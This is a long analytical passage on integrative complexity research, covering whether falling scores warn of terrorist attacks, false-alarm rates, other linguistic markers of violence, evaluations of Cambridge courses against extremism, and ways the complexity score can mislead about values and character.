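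Using a falling score as a warning also depends on tracking the right person. The University of Maryland paper cites an analysis of Russia's decision to seize Crimea in 2014, in which the defence minister's complexity dropped while Vladimir Putin's stayed the same. An observer tracking only Putin would have missed the drop.

Suedfeld and colleagues think the surprise attacks are hard to explain as pure performance. A leader who plans to strike without warning would do better to sound reasonable and open to compromise, but these leaders sounded less so. However, they may have thought that a show of resolve would frighten the other side into concessions. Lying could also have lowered their scores. In a 2008 experiment, people told to lie wrote with less dialectical complexity, so a leader who professes peace while preparing to attack could score lower even if he had thought through every objection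 to the war.

Comparisons of leaders' private and public texts have given mixed results. If leaders simplify only for show, their public statements should become simpler before a war, but not their private papers. Two studies found such a difference and three did not. Private papers are an imperfect check, because leaders may write letters and diaries with later readers in mind.

### The months before a terrorist attack

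The 2011 study by Conway's team found that groups' dialectical and elaborative complexity both rose until about two months before a terrorist attack. A fall would have been the obvious prediction, since terrorist attacks are mostly surprise attacks. In the last month, dialectical complexity fell while elaborative complexity kept rising. Conway's team described this combination as defensive thinking, in which a group that has settled on a course stops crediting objections and builds up the case for its own side. They presented this result as weaker than the standing difference between violent and peaceful groups.

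This pattern would be hard to use as a warning of violence. The two components move in opposite directions, so the overall score might fall, rise or stay the same. The violent groups also differed most from the peaceful ones in elaborative complexity, which rose before attacks. On that component, a group about to attack would score closer to its peaceful counterpart than it had a few months earlier.

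Other results conflict on whether complexity falls before violence. In case studies that Suedfeld published in 2010, the complexity of bin Laden and of two leaders who were not terrorists fell before conflicts, but the number of months varied. The complexity of a government spokesman's editorials also fell before his government's attacks, including attacks on individuals. In an undergraduate thesis, *Conceptual Complexity and Terrorist Rhetoric*, Hunter (2022) expected bin Laden's complexity to drop before attacks, and compared scores for 15 of his texts from 1999 to 2003 with a database of attacks. The scores rose before attacks and more than doubled after 11 September 2001. Fifteen texts are too few to settle much, and Hunter measured conceptual complexity, a related but more trait-like measure than the 1–7 score. But the evidence that scores fall before attacks also comes from small samples.

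### What the texts can't show

Terrorist groups write for an audience, and the person who signs a statement may not have written it. Suedfeld and colleagues think this matters little for most government leaders, but they name exceptions such as Japanese prime ministers, who deliver speeches that officials have written. A propaganda office might be another exception. When several people write a group's statements, a falling score may mean only that a different member has started writing them.

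The effect of translation on scores is also uncertain. The checks that found no difference between originals and official translations covered Russian, German, Hungarian, French and Spanish, but not Arabic, the language of most of these groups. Suedfeld and colleagues saw no reason to expect a different result for non-European languages, but this was an assumption. University of Maryland researchers who wanted to build a forecasting system still listed as an open question whether the measure needs adjusting for Arabic.

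Miller shows how much the choice of archive matters, using a simpler measure. Two psychologists had run LIWC on 52 texts by bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri, which the FBI had collected and translated. They took words such as "but", "except" and "without" as signs of complex thinking. Dobbrick and colleagues found that such words do tend to go with higher complexity scores in online comments, though complexity involves more than using them. In the FBI's texts, they made up an average of 2.72 per cent of bin Laden's words. Miller found 1.9 per cent in a collection translated by a CIA unit and 1.87 per cent in audio tapes he had translated himself.

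In the CIA unit's collection, bin Laden's figures appear to fall before the September 2001 attacks and recover after them. They were 1.32, 0.41 and 0.54 in the year before and 4.55 right afterwards. Miller traced the low figures to particular occasions. At a press conference, bin Laden deferred to better-qualified scholars, and at his son's wedding, he welcomed the guests. The high figure came from the re-release of an interview he had given to an American television network in May 1998, so the apparent recovery reflects, at most, how he was thinking three years before the attacks.

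Miller's example doesn't prove that the 1–7 score would have gone wrong in the same way. A trained scorer who read the wedding speech might have skipped most of it as unscorable. But a scorer who isn't told the source and date, to prevent bias, can't notice that an interview is three years old.

### How many alarms would be false

Nearly all this research starts with a war or an attack and works backwards, so it can show how often scores fell before violence. But an analyst who sees a score fall needs to know how often violence follows, which also depends on how rare attacks are and how often scores fall for other reasons.

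Complexity can fall for many reasons other than planned violence. Suedfeld and colleagues report that it dropped among students as an examination approached, among novelists and scientists in times of social upheaval, and among people nearing death. Mikhail Gorbachev's fell as economic and political problems grew at home. A group whose leader is ill or whose funds have run out might show the same fall as a group preparing a bomb.

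Chance alone would cause some falls in a group's score. Researchers commonly score five paragraphs for each person and period. If a group's outlook never changed and its paragraph scores varied around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two months' averages would have a standard deviation of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63. A drop of half a point or more would then appear in about one month in five. With 50 paragraphs a month, such a drop would appear in fewer than one month in a hundred. Few groups publish that much, and scoring it by hand would be slow. A program such as AutoIC could score it faster but less accurately.

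Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the score falls before most attacks. In a hypothetical example, analysts score 100 extremist groups every month for ten months, which gives 1,000 scores. Attacks follow 20 of these scores. The score falls before 15 of the 20 attacks, which would be a very good detection rate, but it also falls in 10 per cent of the other 980 cases. The analysts get 15 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 87 per cent of their alarms are false, and they get no warning of the other five attacks.

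| Assumed months with attacks, of 1,000 | Assumed share of quiet months with a fall | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 15 | 98 | 87% |
| 20 | 20% | 15 | 196 | 93% |
| 200 | 10% | 150 | 80 | 35% |

The second row uses the rate at which scores fall by chance when five paragraphs are scored each month. In the third row, attacks are ten times as common, and most alarms are correct. But a group that attacks in a fifth of months already has the full attention of the police. For a group at war, such as ISIL in 2014, nearly every month contains attacks, so analysts would learn nothing new from an alarm.

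An alarm that is wrong 87 per cent of the time could still have some use. In the first row, it raises the estimated probability of an attack from 2 per cent to about 13 per cent, which might justify reading a group's other messages more closely but would not justify an arrest. The 13 per cent figure assumes that the score falls before three attacks in four, which no study has established for terrorist groups.

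To test fairly whether a falling score warns of violence, researchers would choose in advance the groups, the number of paragraphs and the size of fall that counts as an alarm. They would then score every month, including months without violence, and publish the hits, misses and false alarms. The University of Maryland paper with "predicting terrorist attacks" in its title sets out a plan but reports no forecasts.

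### Other signs of violence in language

Several researchers have looked for better markers than complexity. Pennebaker counts function words, such as pronouns, prepositions and articles, on the theory that people choose them without much thought and so can't easily control them. Both violent groups in his study changed their language in the month before a violent act and in the month after it, which may reflect a busy period more than a coming attack. According to Miller, the project's closing review, which Conway co-wrote, rated the effects found with LIWC, Pennebaker's word-counting program, among the largest and most consistent of any method. So complexity did not clearly outperform the other methods, even on texts where its supporters had tested it. But the evidence for word counts has the same weakness as the evidence for complexity, since both come from the same few groups and from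 attacks that had already happened.

Another approach is to examine who does what to whom in a text. In *Lethal Words*, Baele, Boyd and colleagues (2023) combine two theories of extremist language. In one, extremists use mainly nouns and adjectives to praise their own group and degrade others. In the other, they use mainly verbs to claim that enemies are attacking their group or plotting against it. Baele and colleagues add, among other things, the "solution", or what the group claims to be doing about its enemies. They expect the solution to separate violent extremists from the rest.

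They tested this on the English-language magazines of ISIS (another name for ISIL) and those of the National Socialist Movement, an American neo-Nazi group that mostly confined itself to intimidation and harassment. A program analysed the grammar of each sentence and extracted combinations of subject, verb and object. Both groups glorified themselves, degraded their enemies and described violent attacks on their own people, but they differed in the solution they offered. When ISIS was the subject and an enemy the object, the most common verb was "kill", which appeared 54 times, followed by "target", "fight" and "massacre". The neo-Nazis' most common verbs were "reject", "condemn" and "stop", which appeared twice each. The ISIS magazines had about three times as many words, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

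This contrast is much easier to see than a gap of a few tenths on the complexity scale. However, ISIS was fighting a war, and its magazines reported battles. The program ignored tense and modal verbs, so it treated "we killed them" and "we should kill them" alike, although the first reports an act and the second may announce one. Baele and colleagues present two cases and make no forecast. Their marker may identify groups that are already violent, but those groups are seldom hard to identify, and a group planning its first attack could keep such verbs out of its magazine.

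Researchers have also looked for signs of identity fusion, a bond with a group or cause so strong that a person can't separate himself from it. In surveys, fused people express more willingness to fight or die for their group. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) estimates fusion from text with a program that uses language models and looks for implied metaphors, such as the group as a family. The researchers tested it on people in Britain and Singapore who had described religious experiences or church services and filled in a fusion questionnaire. The program's estimates correlated with the questionnaire at between .31 and .55. The higher figures came from excluding short texts, which left as few as 21 people.

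That is fairly good evidence that the program measures fusion, and it is more direct than the evidence complexity research has about what bin Laden was thinking. But the people in the test were ordinary believers, so it doesn't show that the program can detect a risk of violence. If the program were used for that, a deeply fused churchgoer would be a false alarm. Wright and colleagues then applied the program to manifestos by 18 violent extremists. They expected writers with personal grievances, such as being fired or bullied, to score lower than ideologues, but found almost no difference. They had no manifestos by people who stayed peaceful, so they couldn't tell how many peaceful writers the program would flag.

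Wright and colleagues report that in earlier work their score improved the predictions of a rival violence-risk index by more than 240 per cent. But they argue that the rival index does no better than chance unless analysts remove its false positives by hand, and a large percentage improvement on a very poor predictor can still leave a poor one. All three researchers have ties to CulturePulse, the firm that collected half of the manifestos. According to the theory behind their score, fusion leads to violence mainly when people also feel that their group is under threat, so a program would have to detect both to predict violence well.

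None of these other measures has been shown to predict attacks better than integrative complexity. Violent verbs separate ISIS from the neo-Nazis very clearly, and the fusion score has been best checked against an independent measure of what it is meant to detect. But a forecast must also be tested on months without attacks and on groups that never attack, and neither Baele and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues did this.

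## Can training in complex thinking draw people away from extremism?

Violent groups tend to write more simply than peaceful ones, but the simple style might come from belonging to such a group, so teaching people to reason in more complex ways would not necessarily keep them out. Between 2007 and 2010, psychologists at Cambridge developed a course on the assumption that such teaching would help. They and their colleagues have since adapted it for use in at least eight countries. *Integrative Complexity Interventions to Prevent and Counter Violent Extremism* (Nemr and Savage, 2019) lists them. Participants' integrative complexity scores often rise by the last day of these courses, but there is much less evidence on whether participants become less likely to support or join an extremist group.

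### From the value pluralism model to a course

Liht and Savage (2013), in *Preventing Violent Extremism through Value Complexity*, argue that extremist recruiters of every kind promote one value, such as justice for the oppressed, and exclude others, such as liberty. Borrowing from Berlin, they call this value monism. Their method has three steps. Participants first hear several people defend different positions on a contested issue. They then look for the value behind each position, including those they dislike, and ask themselves how much they care about that value. Finally, they practise stating how the values could be combined or traded off.

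The first step teaches differentiation and the last teaches integration. The middle step comes straight from Tetlock's value pluralism model, in which people do the extra work of complex reasoning when two values they care about conflict. Ben ranked freedom 2nd and equality 17th, so he had an easy answer about private schools. A course of this kind would try to make him notice that he cares about equality too, without arguing with him about freedom. His easy answer should then feel less satisfactory. Liht and Savage think this makes the method acceptable to religious people, since nobody asks them to give up or tone down a belief.

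Tetlock's prediction concerns values of nearly equal importance, but the course's facilitators encourage participants to accept both values to some degree, even a small one, which Ben already does. The 1996 revision of the model raises another difficulty, because people refuse to trade off values their community holds sacred, and religious communities have many of these. Liht and Savage know that sacred values motivate some extremists. They hope participants will find solutions that protect both sacred and secular values, which may be possible in some disputes but not in others.

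They offer the course as primary prevention, meaning it is for a broad population, most of whom show no sign of the problem. They compare it to the public health measures that contained infectious diseases in the nineteenth century, before anyone fully understood germs. Health officials could count the sick to find out whether a measure was working, but few of the young people on a course would ever have become violent, so counting cases of violence can hardly show whether the course works.

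### "Being Muslim Being British"

The European Commission and the British Home Office paid for the first course, "Being Muslim Being British", and its designers consulted imams and Muslim community leaders. The course has eight two-hour sessions for people aged 16 and over who have encountered extremist arguments or may encounter them.

In the first session, participants watch filmed interviews with four influential Muslims on how young Muslims should live in the West. One wants an international caliphate, one recommends personal piety kept apart from the surrounding society, one favours integrating while keeping the faith, and one supports jihadism. The facilitator then marks a line on the floor, with communal values at one end and individualism at the other. Participants stand where they think each speaker belongs, and they usually disagree, which helps make disagreement feel normal. They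 then place themselves on the line and talk about the pressures that influenced their choice.

The second session is about marriage. Suitors try to persuade "Aisha" to marry them, while other participants play her parents, her friends and the community's religious leaders. Aisha and her friends argue for her choice, the rest argue for the family's, and the group looks for an arrangement that gives both sides something.

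The course uses the same floor exercise for other pairs of values: religious and scientific knowledge, similarity and difference between men and women, free markets and clerical control of the economy, activism and passivity in response to events abroad, and pleasure and self-restraint. In the sixth session, participants compare decision-making in a democracy and under a caliphate. When they described the two in words, they found nothing in common. Then they mimed both for an imaginary visitor from Mars and noticed that each involved some consultation and some leadership. Other exercises teach them to spot rhetorical tricks, such as caricature, and to listen to both sides of a real quarrel that one of them has had. The eighth session ends with participants discussing their own projects and the course.

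### What changed, and what did not

Five youth practitioners, including a Muslim university chaplain, received one day of training and then taught the course to 81 people in seven groups. The participants' average age was about 19. The study had no control group, which Liht and Savage attributed to a lack of time and money.

Liht and Savage measured complexity in two ways, one of which was to record each group's first and last discussions. Paragraphs from the first had a median score of 1 and paragraphs from the last a median of 3, and the score rose in all seven groups. They give no effect size, but their test statistic implies that a random late paragraph would score higher than a random early one about 91 times in 100, counting ties as half. That is a very large change for sixteen hours of teaching.

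Much of the difference between the first and last discussions may be due to their subjects. The first was about whether a McDonald's halal hamburger is truly Islamic, and the last was partly about what participants had got out of the course. People talking about eight sessions on different points of view will mention different points of view. Coders could also probably tell which paragraphs came from the last discussion, although Liht and Savage had shuffled them.

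The same problem affects their evidence that participants came to care about more values. They counted how often each of Schwartz's ten basic values came up in a discussion. Mentions of stimulation, which covers novelty and new information, rose from an average of 0.5 per group to 8.7, mainly because participants said they appreciated the new ideas in the course. The first recordings also lasted up to twenty minutes and the last ones at least twenty, so participants had more time to mention any value in the last ones.

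The other measure was better designed. Participants wrote answers to three moral dilemmas before the course and three different ones after it, and in six of the seven groups half the participants got the two sets in the opposite order. In one dilemma, a waiter called Husain gets a better job that will pay for his son's Islamic school, but he may have to serve alcohol. Someone who has learned to take both values seriously should reason in a complex way about this kind of conflict. Among the 54 people who wrote both times, the average score was 2.08 before the course and 2.12 after it, which was not a significant difference.

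Liht and Savage suggest that the dilemmas were too detailed, that participants had to write on the spot, and that many people score 1 on any test of complexity. These explanations are not very convincing. Before the course, participants scored higher in writing than in discussion, so the dilemmas were not too hard to allow complex reasoning. A young man who meets a recruiter may also have to think on the spot about a problem he hasn't been prepared for.

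The one change in the written answers was that the share in which the writer looked for a compromise or a solution that suited both sides rose from 33 to 73 per cent. This is encouraging because it concerns what people would do, not how they would argue for it. But the published percentages match a sample of 24 answers before the course and 22 after it, while the 54 participants wrote 162 in total each time. Liht and Savage write only that they coded "various" responses, and a selection that small could easily mislead.

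The NSW Government in Australia lists the gains in group discussion as the course's key takeaways. A youth worker who relied on that listing would expect rather more from the course than the results from the dilemmas justify.

### Scotland, Kenya and Indonesia

The team then changed the written test. *I SEE! Scotland* (Boyd-MacMillan, Andrews Fearon and colleagues, 2016) evaluated a course meant to reduce hostility between Protestants and Catholics. Because many Scots feel untouched by that conflict, the sessions covered broad topics such as life in Scotland, confidence and close relationships, and raised sectarian issues within them. Participants acted out conflicts from opposing sides and learned a little about how the brain reacts to threat, and the organisers banned very sugary drinks and snacks to help them concentrate. Because the course combined so many elements, it would be hard to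 tell whether conflicts between values had caused any rise in scores.

The 104 participants were between 13 and 65 years old and included school pupils, teachers, prisoners and recovering drug addicts. Before and after the course, they named the community they most identified with and the one most opposed to it, and wrote a paragraph about each. The average score for paragraphs about the opposing community rose from 1.30 to 1.84, an increase of about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Boyd-MacMillan and colleagues give no corresponding result for paragraphs about people's own communities. That result could have shown whether participants had changed their view of their opponents or had become more willing to write carefully about any subject.

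The average score after the course was still below 2, and very different changes could have produced it. If every answer scored either 1 or 3, the share that recognised two legitimate views would have risen from 15 to 42 per cent, which would be a substantial achievement. If most of the movement was from 1 to 2, participants had mainly learned to write "some of them" instead of "they", which would be a modest one.

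The Scottish course also had no control group. Participants answered the same questions twice, the second time in front of people they had come to trust, which could have led them to write longer and more relaxed answers. In the course's favour, newly trained community members taught nine of the twelve groups, so the gains probably did not depend on having a gifted psychologist as the teacher.

Most of these participants were not extremists, but a course in Nairobi came closer to that population. According to Nemr and Savage, independent assessors judged eight of its 24 participants vulnerable to extremism, and six of those eight had belonged to al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group. In *Preventing Violent Extremism in Kenya through Value Complexity*, Savage, Khan and Liht (2014) report that participants' scores rose significantly in their written answers, and that they recognised some validity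 in different viewpoints in every final presentation. The Kenyan and Scottish results make it less likely that the method works only in conversation.

Putra, Erikha and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing integrative complexity on convicted terrorists in Indonesia*, held four meetings with 38 convicted terrorists. The meetings focused on humanity, peace and harmony between groups. The researchers scored 59 randomly chosen statements for integrative complexity, which was higher in the second, third and fourth meetings than in the first. Differences between meetings accounted for about a quarter of the relevant variation (partial eta squared = .252).

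That is a large effect, and it came from men and women whom few other researchers in this field have reached. Its cause is hard to determine. People may explain themselves more fully at a second meeting with strangers than at the first, whatever the subject, and someone with a terrorism conviction has an obvious reason to sound reasonable. The test appears to treat the 59 statements as separate cases, although some must have come from the same person, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The meetings also promoted particular ideas, whereas the Cambridge courses try to change how people reason and leave the conclusions to them, so the Indonesian result is weak evidence for the Cambridge method.

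### Learning to think, or learning how to answer

The averages from the British and Scottish courses show a pattern that neither evaluation discusses. The figures for British group discussions are averages over all the paragraphs.

| Course and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| British, group discussion | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| British, written dilemmas | 2.08 | 2.12 |
| Scottish, written answers about the opposing community | 1.30 | 1.84 |
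| Scottish, final presentation | not measured | 3.11 |

At the end of both courses, participants scored an average of about 3 when speaking and about 2 when writing, although written accounts usually score higher than transcribed speech. The likely reason is the topic of the speech. In Scotland, each participant had to tell the group what learning about integrative complexity (IC) had meant to them, how they were using it and what difference it was making. Participants also knew the name of the quality the researchers wanted to hear, and one British participant remarked, "I think IC is in Islam anyway".

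Boyd-MacMillan and colleagues argue that the integrative complexity score is not easy to fake, because it measures the structure of what people say, and they think this structure is largely outside conscious control. In their view, someone trying to make a good impression could produce only a small, temporary rise, and coders could detect it from the context.

Their own data can't settle this. The Scottish gain in writing was small, about half a point, and they did not repeat the written test months later to see whether it lasted. There is also some evidence that people can think in more complex ways when asked. Buchanan, Harriger and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberation, Cognitive Complexity, and Political Engagement*, cite a 1992 experiment in which people did so when researchers prompted them. If a prompt is enough, sixteen hours of teaching may work partly by prompting people in the same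 way.

"Faking" is probably the wrong word, because a participant can sincerely adopt a way of talking that suits the setting. Tetlock's revised model predicts that people adapt to an audience whose preferences they know, and by the eighth session participants know that the facilitator likes balance.

A learned way of answering could still be useful. Boyd-MacMillan and colleagues say they aim to increase people's capacity to manage their own complexity, so a person who can reason in a more complex way when he chooses to has gained what they set out to teach. One Scottish prisoner reported that he could now keep a debate from turning into a fight, and sometimes calm the other person too. But he said this in front of the people who had taught him. The important question for extremism is whether he would use the skill when his teachers weren't watching, he was angry, and his friends expected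 him to take their side.

Buchanan and colleagues offer the best evidence that the effects of training can last. Thirty students at an American college practised structured discussion of public issues over four years. Ten years after graduating, they described citizenship in more complex ways than a matched group of classmates, and were more willing to discuss politics with people who disagreed. But the college had chosen the thirty from 70 applicants, so they may have differed from their classmates to begin with, although the researchers tried to recruit the comparison group in a similar way. The thirty had also studied citizenship, the subject they were later asked to describe. And because the programme ran for four years at a liberal arts college, its results may not apply to a sixteen-hour course in a youth club.

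### Who evaluates the courses, and how

The people who develop the courses have also run most of the evaluations. Savage and Fearon (2021), in *Increasing Cognitive Complexity and Meta-Awareness Among At-Risk Youth in Bosnia-Herzegovina*, studied 121 young Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. Peracha, Savage and colleagues (2022) studied youths detained for violent extremism in Pakistan. Peracha directs the centre involved, and Savage directs the company behind the courses. Even honest researchers with a stake in a course can put the most flattering of several measures first.

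Independent evaluation also has a drawback. *Seen but Not Heard* (2025), a study by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, recommends that youth programmes be evaluated by trusted adults who know the young people well, and warns that outside evaluators are less likely to get useful results. The concerns about independence and trust both seem reasonable, and splitting the work would address them. A familiar youth worker could collect the answers, and scorers with no connection to the course could mark them without knowing who had taken it.

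The evidence in the wider field is no better. *Cutting through Complexity* (2025), a book on European programmes against violent extremism, finds a serious lack of evaluations, and the few that exist vary too much to compare easily. In a 2026 conference abstract, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver list reasons why such programmes may work in the laboratory but fail outside it. Among them, some people refuse to take part, for reasons that researchers don't understand well, and taking a test can itself produce part of the effect. Refusal is a particular problem for a course on seeing other points of view, since a committed extremist has little reason to sign up.

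A course like this can't realistically be tested for its direct effect on violence. If one participant in 1,000 would otherwise commit an act of violence, and the course halved that risk, a randomised trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It is therefore unfair to criticise the Cambridge team for not having shown a fall in violence.

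A trial that measured only complexity scores would cost far less. About 33 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain as large as the Scottish one, or perhaps twice that many, because people who take a course together influence one another. Half the volunteers could take the course immediately and the other half six months later. Everyone would write about an unfamiliar dilemma just before the second group started.

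The same trial could test the claim that links complexity to extremism. Liht and Savage argue, citing a 1992 study, that people are most receptive to messages about as complex as their own thinking. If so, people who had taken the course should find a recruiter's video less persuasive than those still waiting to take the course do. Researchers could check this six months later by showing both groups the video without mentioning integrative complexity.

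## When does a low or a high score mislead?

The Cambridge courses treat a higher complexity score as an improvement. That makes sense if people who reason in more complex ways also tend to be more decent, more honest, more attached to several values or more often right. The evidence for these links is weaker than the word "complex" implies, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Compromising with slavery

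Tetlock, Armor and Peterson studied how complexly the rival camps reasoned in the American debate over slavery before the Civil War. Abolitionists wanted to end slavery everywhere. Their most militant opponents, whom historians call fire-eaters, wanted to protect it even if the South had to leave the Union. They report that simple reasoners were over-represented at both extremes, and complex reasoners were over-represented among two groups in between, the Free-Soil Republicans and the Buchanan Democrats.

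Free-Soil Republicans wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories but leave it alone in the states that already had it. Buchanan Democrats followed James Buchanan, president from 1857 to 1861, who supported admitting Kansas as a slave state. Both groups would have kept millions of people enslaved to keep the Union peaceful.

The value pluralism model explains this pattern well. For the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, the freedom of the slaves outranked property, the Constitution and the Union, and in the first issue of his newspaper, in 1831, he announced that he had no wish to write about slavery with moderation. For a fire-eater, the slaveholder's property and his state's independence came first. Each could dismiss whatever spoke against his position. A Free-Soil Republican who hated slavery but dreaded a war could not dismiss either concern, so he had to work out how far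 to go. Two invented passages illustrate the difference:

> "Slavery is the theft of human beings. No law that protects it deserves obedience, and no party that bargains with it deserves a vote."

> "Slavery is wrong, but trying to abolish it in the South would bring war. If we keep it out of the West, the slave states will slowly lose power in Congress, and we can end it by law. The harder we push now, the less likely that becomes."

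A scorer would give the abolitionist's passage a 1 and the Free-Soiler's about a 5, but most people today would say the abolitionist was right about what mattered most.

A high score can mislead because scorers check whether a writer connects the considerations he has recognised, but not whether he has recognised the important ones. A Buchanan Democrat could have weighed the slaveholders' property against the unity of his party, explained how each depended on the other, and earned a 5 without mentioning the slaves. Scorers also don't check how much weight a writer gives each consideration, so trading off the suffering of slaves against the profits from cotton counts as complex reasoning even though it is monstrous.

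Abolitionists and pro-slavery fire-eaters both reasoned simply, so a low score did not distinguish the camp that most people now admire from the one they find most repellent, and it does not show that simple reasoners are better people. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of simple and complex thinkers depend on the observer. They list political moderation among the flattering traits of complex thinkers and extremity among the unflattering traits of simple ones, but add that anyone could easily reverse this, and give slavery as an example.

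Value conflict may not be the whole explanation, because holding power may also raise complexity. Buchanan's followers governed the country while abolitionists held few offices, and Gruenfeld's Supreme Court justices wrote more simply in dissent than in the majority. Politicians also choose their words for voters, which may be why conservative politicians speak more simply than liberal ones even though conservative voters don't speak more simply than liberal voters. Neither explanation would make complexity a better measure of moral worth, since the score would partly reflect holding office or appealing to voters.

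### Arguing against one's own belief

People can also write in ways that don't match their thinking. In 2008, Lucian Conway and his colleagues found that people who argued against their own belief gave less weight to opposing views (lower dialectical complexity) and developed the assigned view in more connected ways (higher elaborative complexity) than people who argued for what they believed.

Suppose a student who supports medical experiments on animals has to write an essay against them. A sincere opponent might write, "Some of these experiments have saved lives, but I still think we have no right to do them." The student is more likely to leave out the lives saved and might instead explain that animal results transfer badly to humans, that bad results waste money, and that the waste delays better methods. He may fear that any concession would give him away, or he may find it easier to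 add arguments than to imagine how a sincere opponent holds the view despite the objections.

His essay argues against experiments he supports, so its scores are misleading about how he thinks. Its dialectical score is low, although he knows the case for the experiments better than most of their opponents do because he believes it. The essay also gets a high elaborative score for arguments that don't convince him.

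This combination is not a reliable sign of lying, because committed believers can produce it too. Conway's team found it among terrorist groups in the last month before an attack. The terrorists presumably held their view firmly, unlike the students in the 2008 experiment, who were defending a view they rejected. Barristers and press officers also routinely make one-sided cases without lying or being fanatics. An analyst who finds the combination in a text can tell that the writer is making a case, but not whether he believes it.

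### What complex people are like

Even if a score misleads about a text's sincerity, it might still be a good guide to the kind of person who usually writes complexly. Tetlock and colleagues examined this with a flattering and an unflattering portrait of each style. Complex thinkers are open-minded and creative in the flattering portrait, and indecisive and self-absorbed in the unflattering one. Simple thinkers are decisive, principled and loyal in the flattering portrait, and rigid and quick to judge in the unflattering one.

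They then compared these portraits with data on 131 business students at Berkeley. Each student wrote stories about six pictures, such as a man at his desk or two women in a laboratory, and two coders scored the stories for integrative complexity. The students' average scores ranged from 1.0 to 4.0, with a mean of 2.2. The students also filled in personality questionnaires, and 94 of them were observed over a weekend. Ten to twelve personality assessors met them at meals, in interviews and over a game of charades. A separate team of managerial assessors judged them on office tasks, such as answering 21 urgent memos in three hours. None of the assessors knew the complexity scores.

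| Who judged | Went with higher complexity | Went with lower complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | Preferring to keep options open (.56), intuition (.41), creative personality (.27) | Achieving by conforming (-.39), orderliness (-.31), responsibility (-.28) |
| Personality assessors | Rebellious (.34), resentful (.33), courageous (.31), selfish (.31) | Reliable (-.31), considerate (-.22), kind (-.20) |
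| Managerial assessors | Initiative (.22), objectivity about oneself (.21) | None significant |

*The figures are correlations with the complexity score.*

The evidence partly supported every portrait. Complex students described themselves as empathetic on questionnaires, but the people who ate and played charades with them found them cold. Simple students struck the assessors as warm and dependable, but also suggestible. The two teams may have disagreed because they saw the students in different settings, and an independent mind is more useful for answering memos than for playing charades. Another possible reason is that the complex students, who were slightly less keen on the weekend, let it show.

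The assessors' own standards probably mattered as well. The more complex a woman was, the more critical and sceptical she seemed to the assessors (a correlation of .44) and the less warm (-.43). Among men, these correlations were much weaker (.12 and -.05). Perhaps the complex women really were harsher, but the assessors may also have disliked in a woman the scepticism they tolerated in a man.

The correlations are too small for judging individuals. Tetlock and colleagues combined the items most closely related to complexity into four broad factors, and complexity correlated at .21 with disagreeableness and at -.43 with conscientiousness. If scores follow bell curves, roughly 57% of students in the upper half for complexity would also be in the upper half for disagreeableness, compared with 50% by chance. Even 57% is probably too high, because the factors included only items that correlated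 with complexity at more than .25 in the same sample. The number of significant correlations is harder to attribute to chance, because 18 of the 100 statements on one of the assessors' forms correlated significantly with complexity, when about five would be expected by chance alone.

This study is good evidence that the score reflects something lasting about a person, because a score based on stories about pictures would otherwise be unrelated to how people behave over a weekend. But it gives an employer, or a course for young people, little reason to prefer one style. Complexity did not correlate significantly with scores on the business school aptitude test (.08 for verbal ability and .10 for mathematics). The consequences of each style also depend on the situation, since a simple thinker's loyalty would help in a lifeboat but be dangerous in a violent sect.

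### A single value behind a complex text

A complexity score might still be informative about values. Tetlock's model predicts that people who hold two conflicting values dear will reason more complexly, and it is easy to reverse the inference and conclude that a complex writer must hold several values. The following argument, about closing a coal mine, shows why that fails:

> "The dust shortens the miners' lives, so we lose happiness every year the mine stays open. But the mine pays 400 families, and men without work drink and despair, so closing it would reduce happiness too. New jobs are coming slowly, so the harm from closing shrinks each year, while the harm from the dust grows as lungs get worse. We should close the mine in the year when the two harms are equal."

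A scorer would probably give this a 5 or more, because the writer recognises health and wages as distinct considerations, explains how the balance between them changes, and derives a date from it. But he values health and wages only because they produce happiness. If he learned that miners were just as happy with bad lungs, he would stop counting the dust as a harm.

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* is one of the fourteen philosophical works whose average AutoIC score was higher than that of presidents' speeches. Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He still defended truthfulness, justice and the love of virtue because he thought people are happier when they and others keep to them, and he thought that when two such rules conflict, their effect on happiness should settle the matter. Some philosophers doubt that his distinction between higher and lower pleasures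 is compatible with a single value, but the score doesn't depend on whether they are right.

Monists may even find it easiest to reach the highest level of the scale. A 7 requires a general principle that explains how the particular considerations interact, and a utilitarian always has one ready. Someone who agrees with Berlin that liberty and equality share no common measure can explain the trade-off between them, which is enough for a 5, but will often deny that any further principle determines how much of one to give up for the other. He could still reach a 7, for instance with a general account of who should decide such conflicts and why, but he has to find that principle case by case. Even the invented letter about banning a party, which illustrated a 7 with the principle that limits on freedom exist to preserve freedom, could come from someone who cares only about political freedom.

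Scorers cannot avoid this problem by reading more carefully, because differentiation means recognising several dimensions of an issue, whether or not the writer values each for its own sake. One of the business students wrote a story about Karl, an engineer torn between his family and a promotion. It scored 3, but the student may have cared about both or neither.

A high score could be weak evidence of pluralism even if pluralists produced high-scoring texts more often than monists. Suppose they did so twice as often, and a reader initially thought a writer was equally likely to be a monist or a pluralist. One high-scoring essay would raise the probability of pluralism from a half to two thirds, leaving a one in three chance that the writer was a monist.

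### Several values and one simple answer

Conversely, a simple text doesn't show that its writer holds few values, because several values can support the same conclusion. A woman who cares deeply about freedom, equality, compassion and the rule of law has four reasons to oppose the police torturing suspects, and none to support it. She can sincerely write "Torture is cruel and lawless, and nobody should ever do it", which scores 1. A man who cares only about the rule of law could write almost the same thing.

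Some abolitionists may have reached a simple conclusion from many values, since freedom, equality, Christian charity and the integrity of families all counted against slavery. They would still have had to rank the Union or peace lower, but they could have done so while valuing both. The slavery study is therefore poor evidence that abolitionists were monists, although it fits the idea that they felt little conflict.

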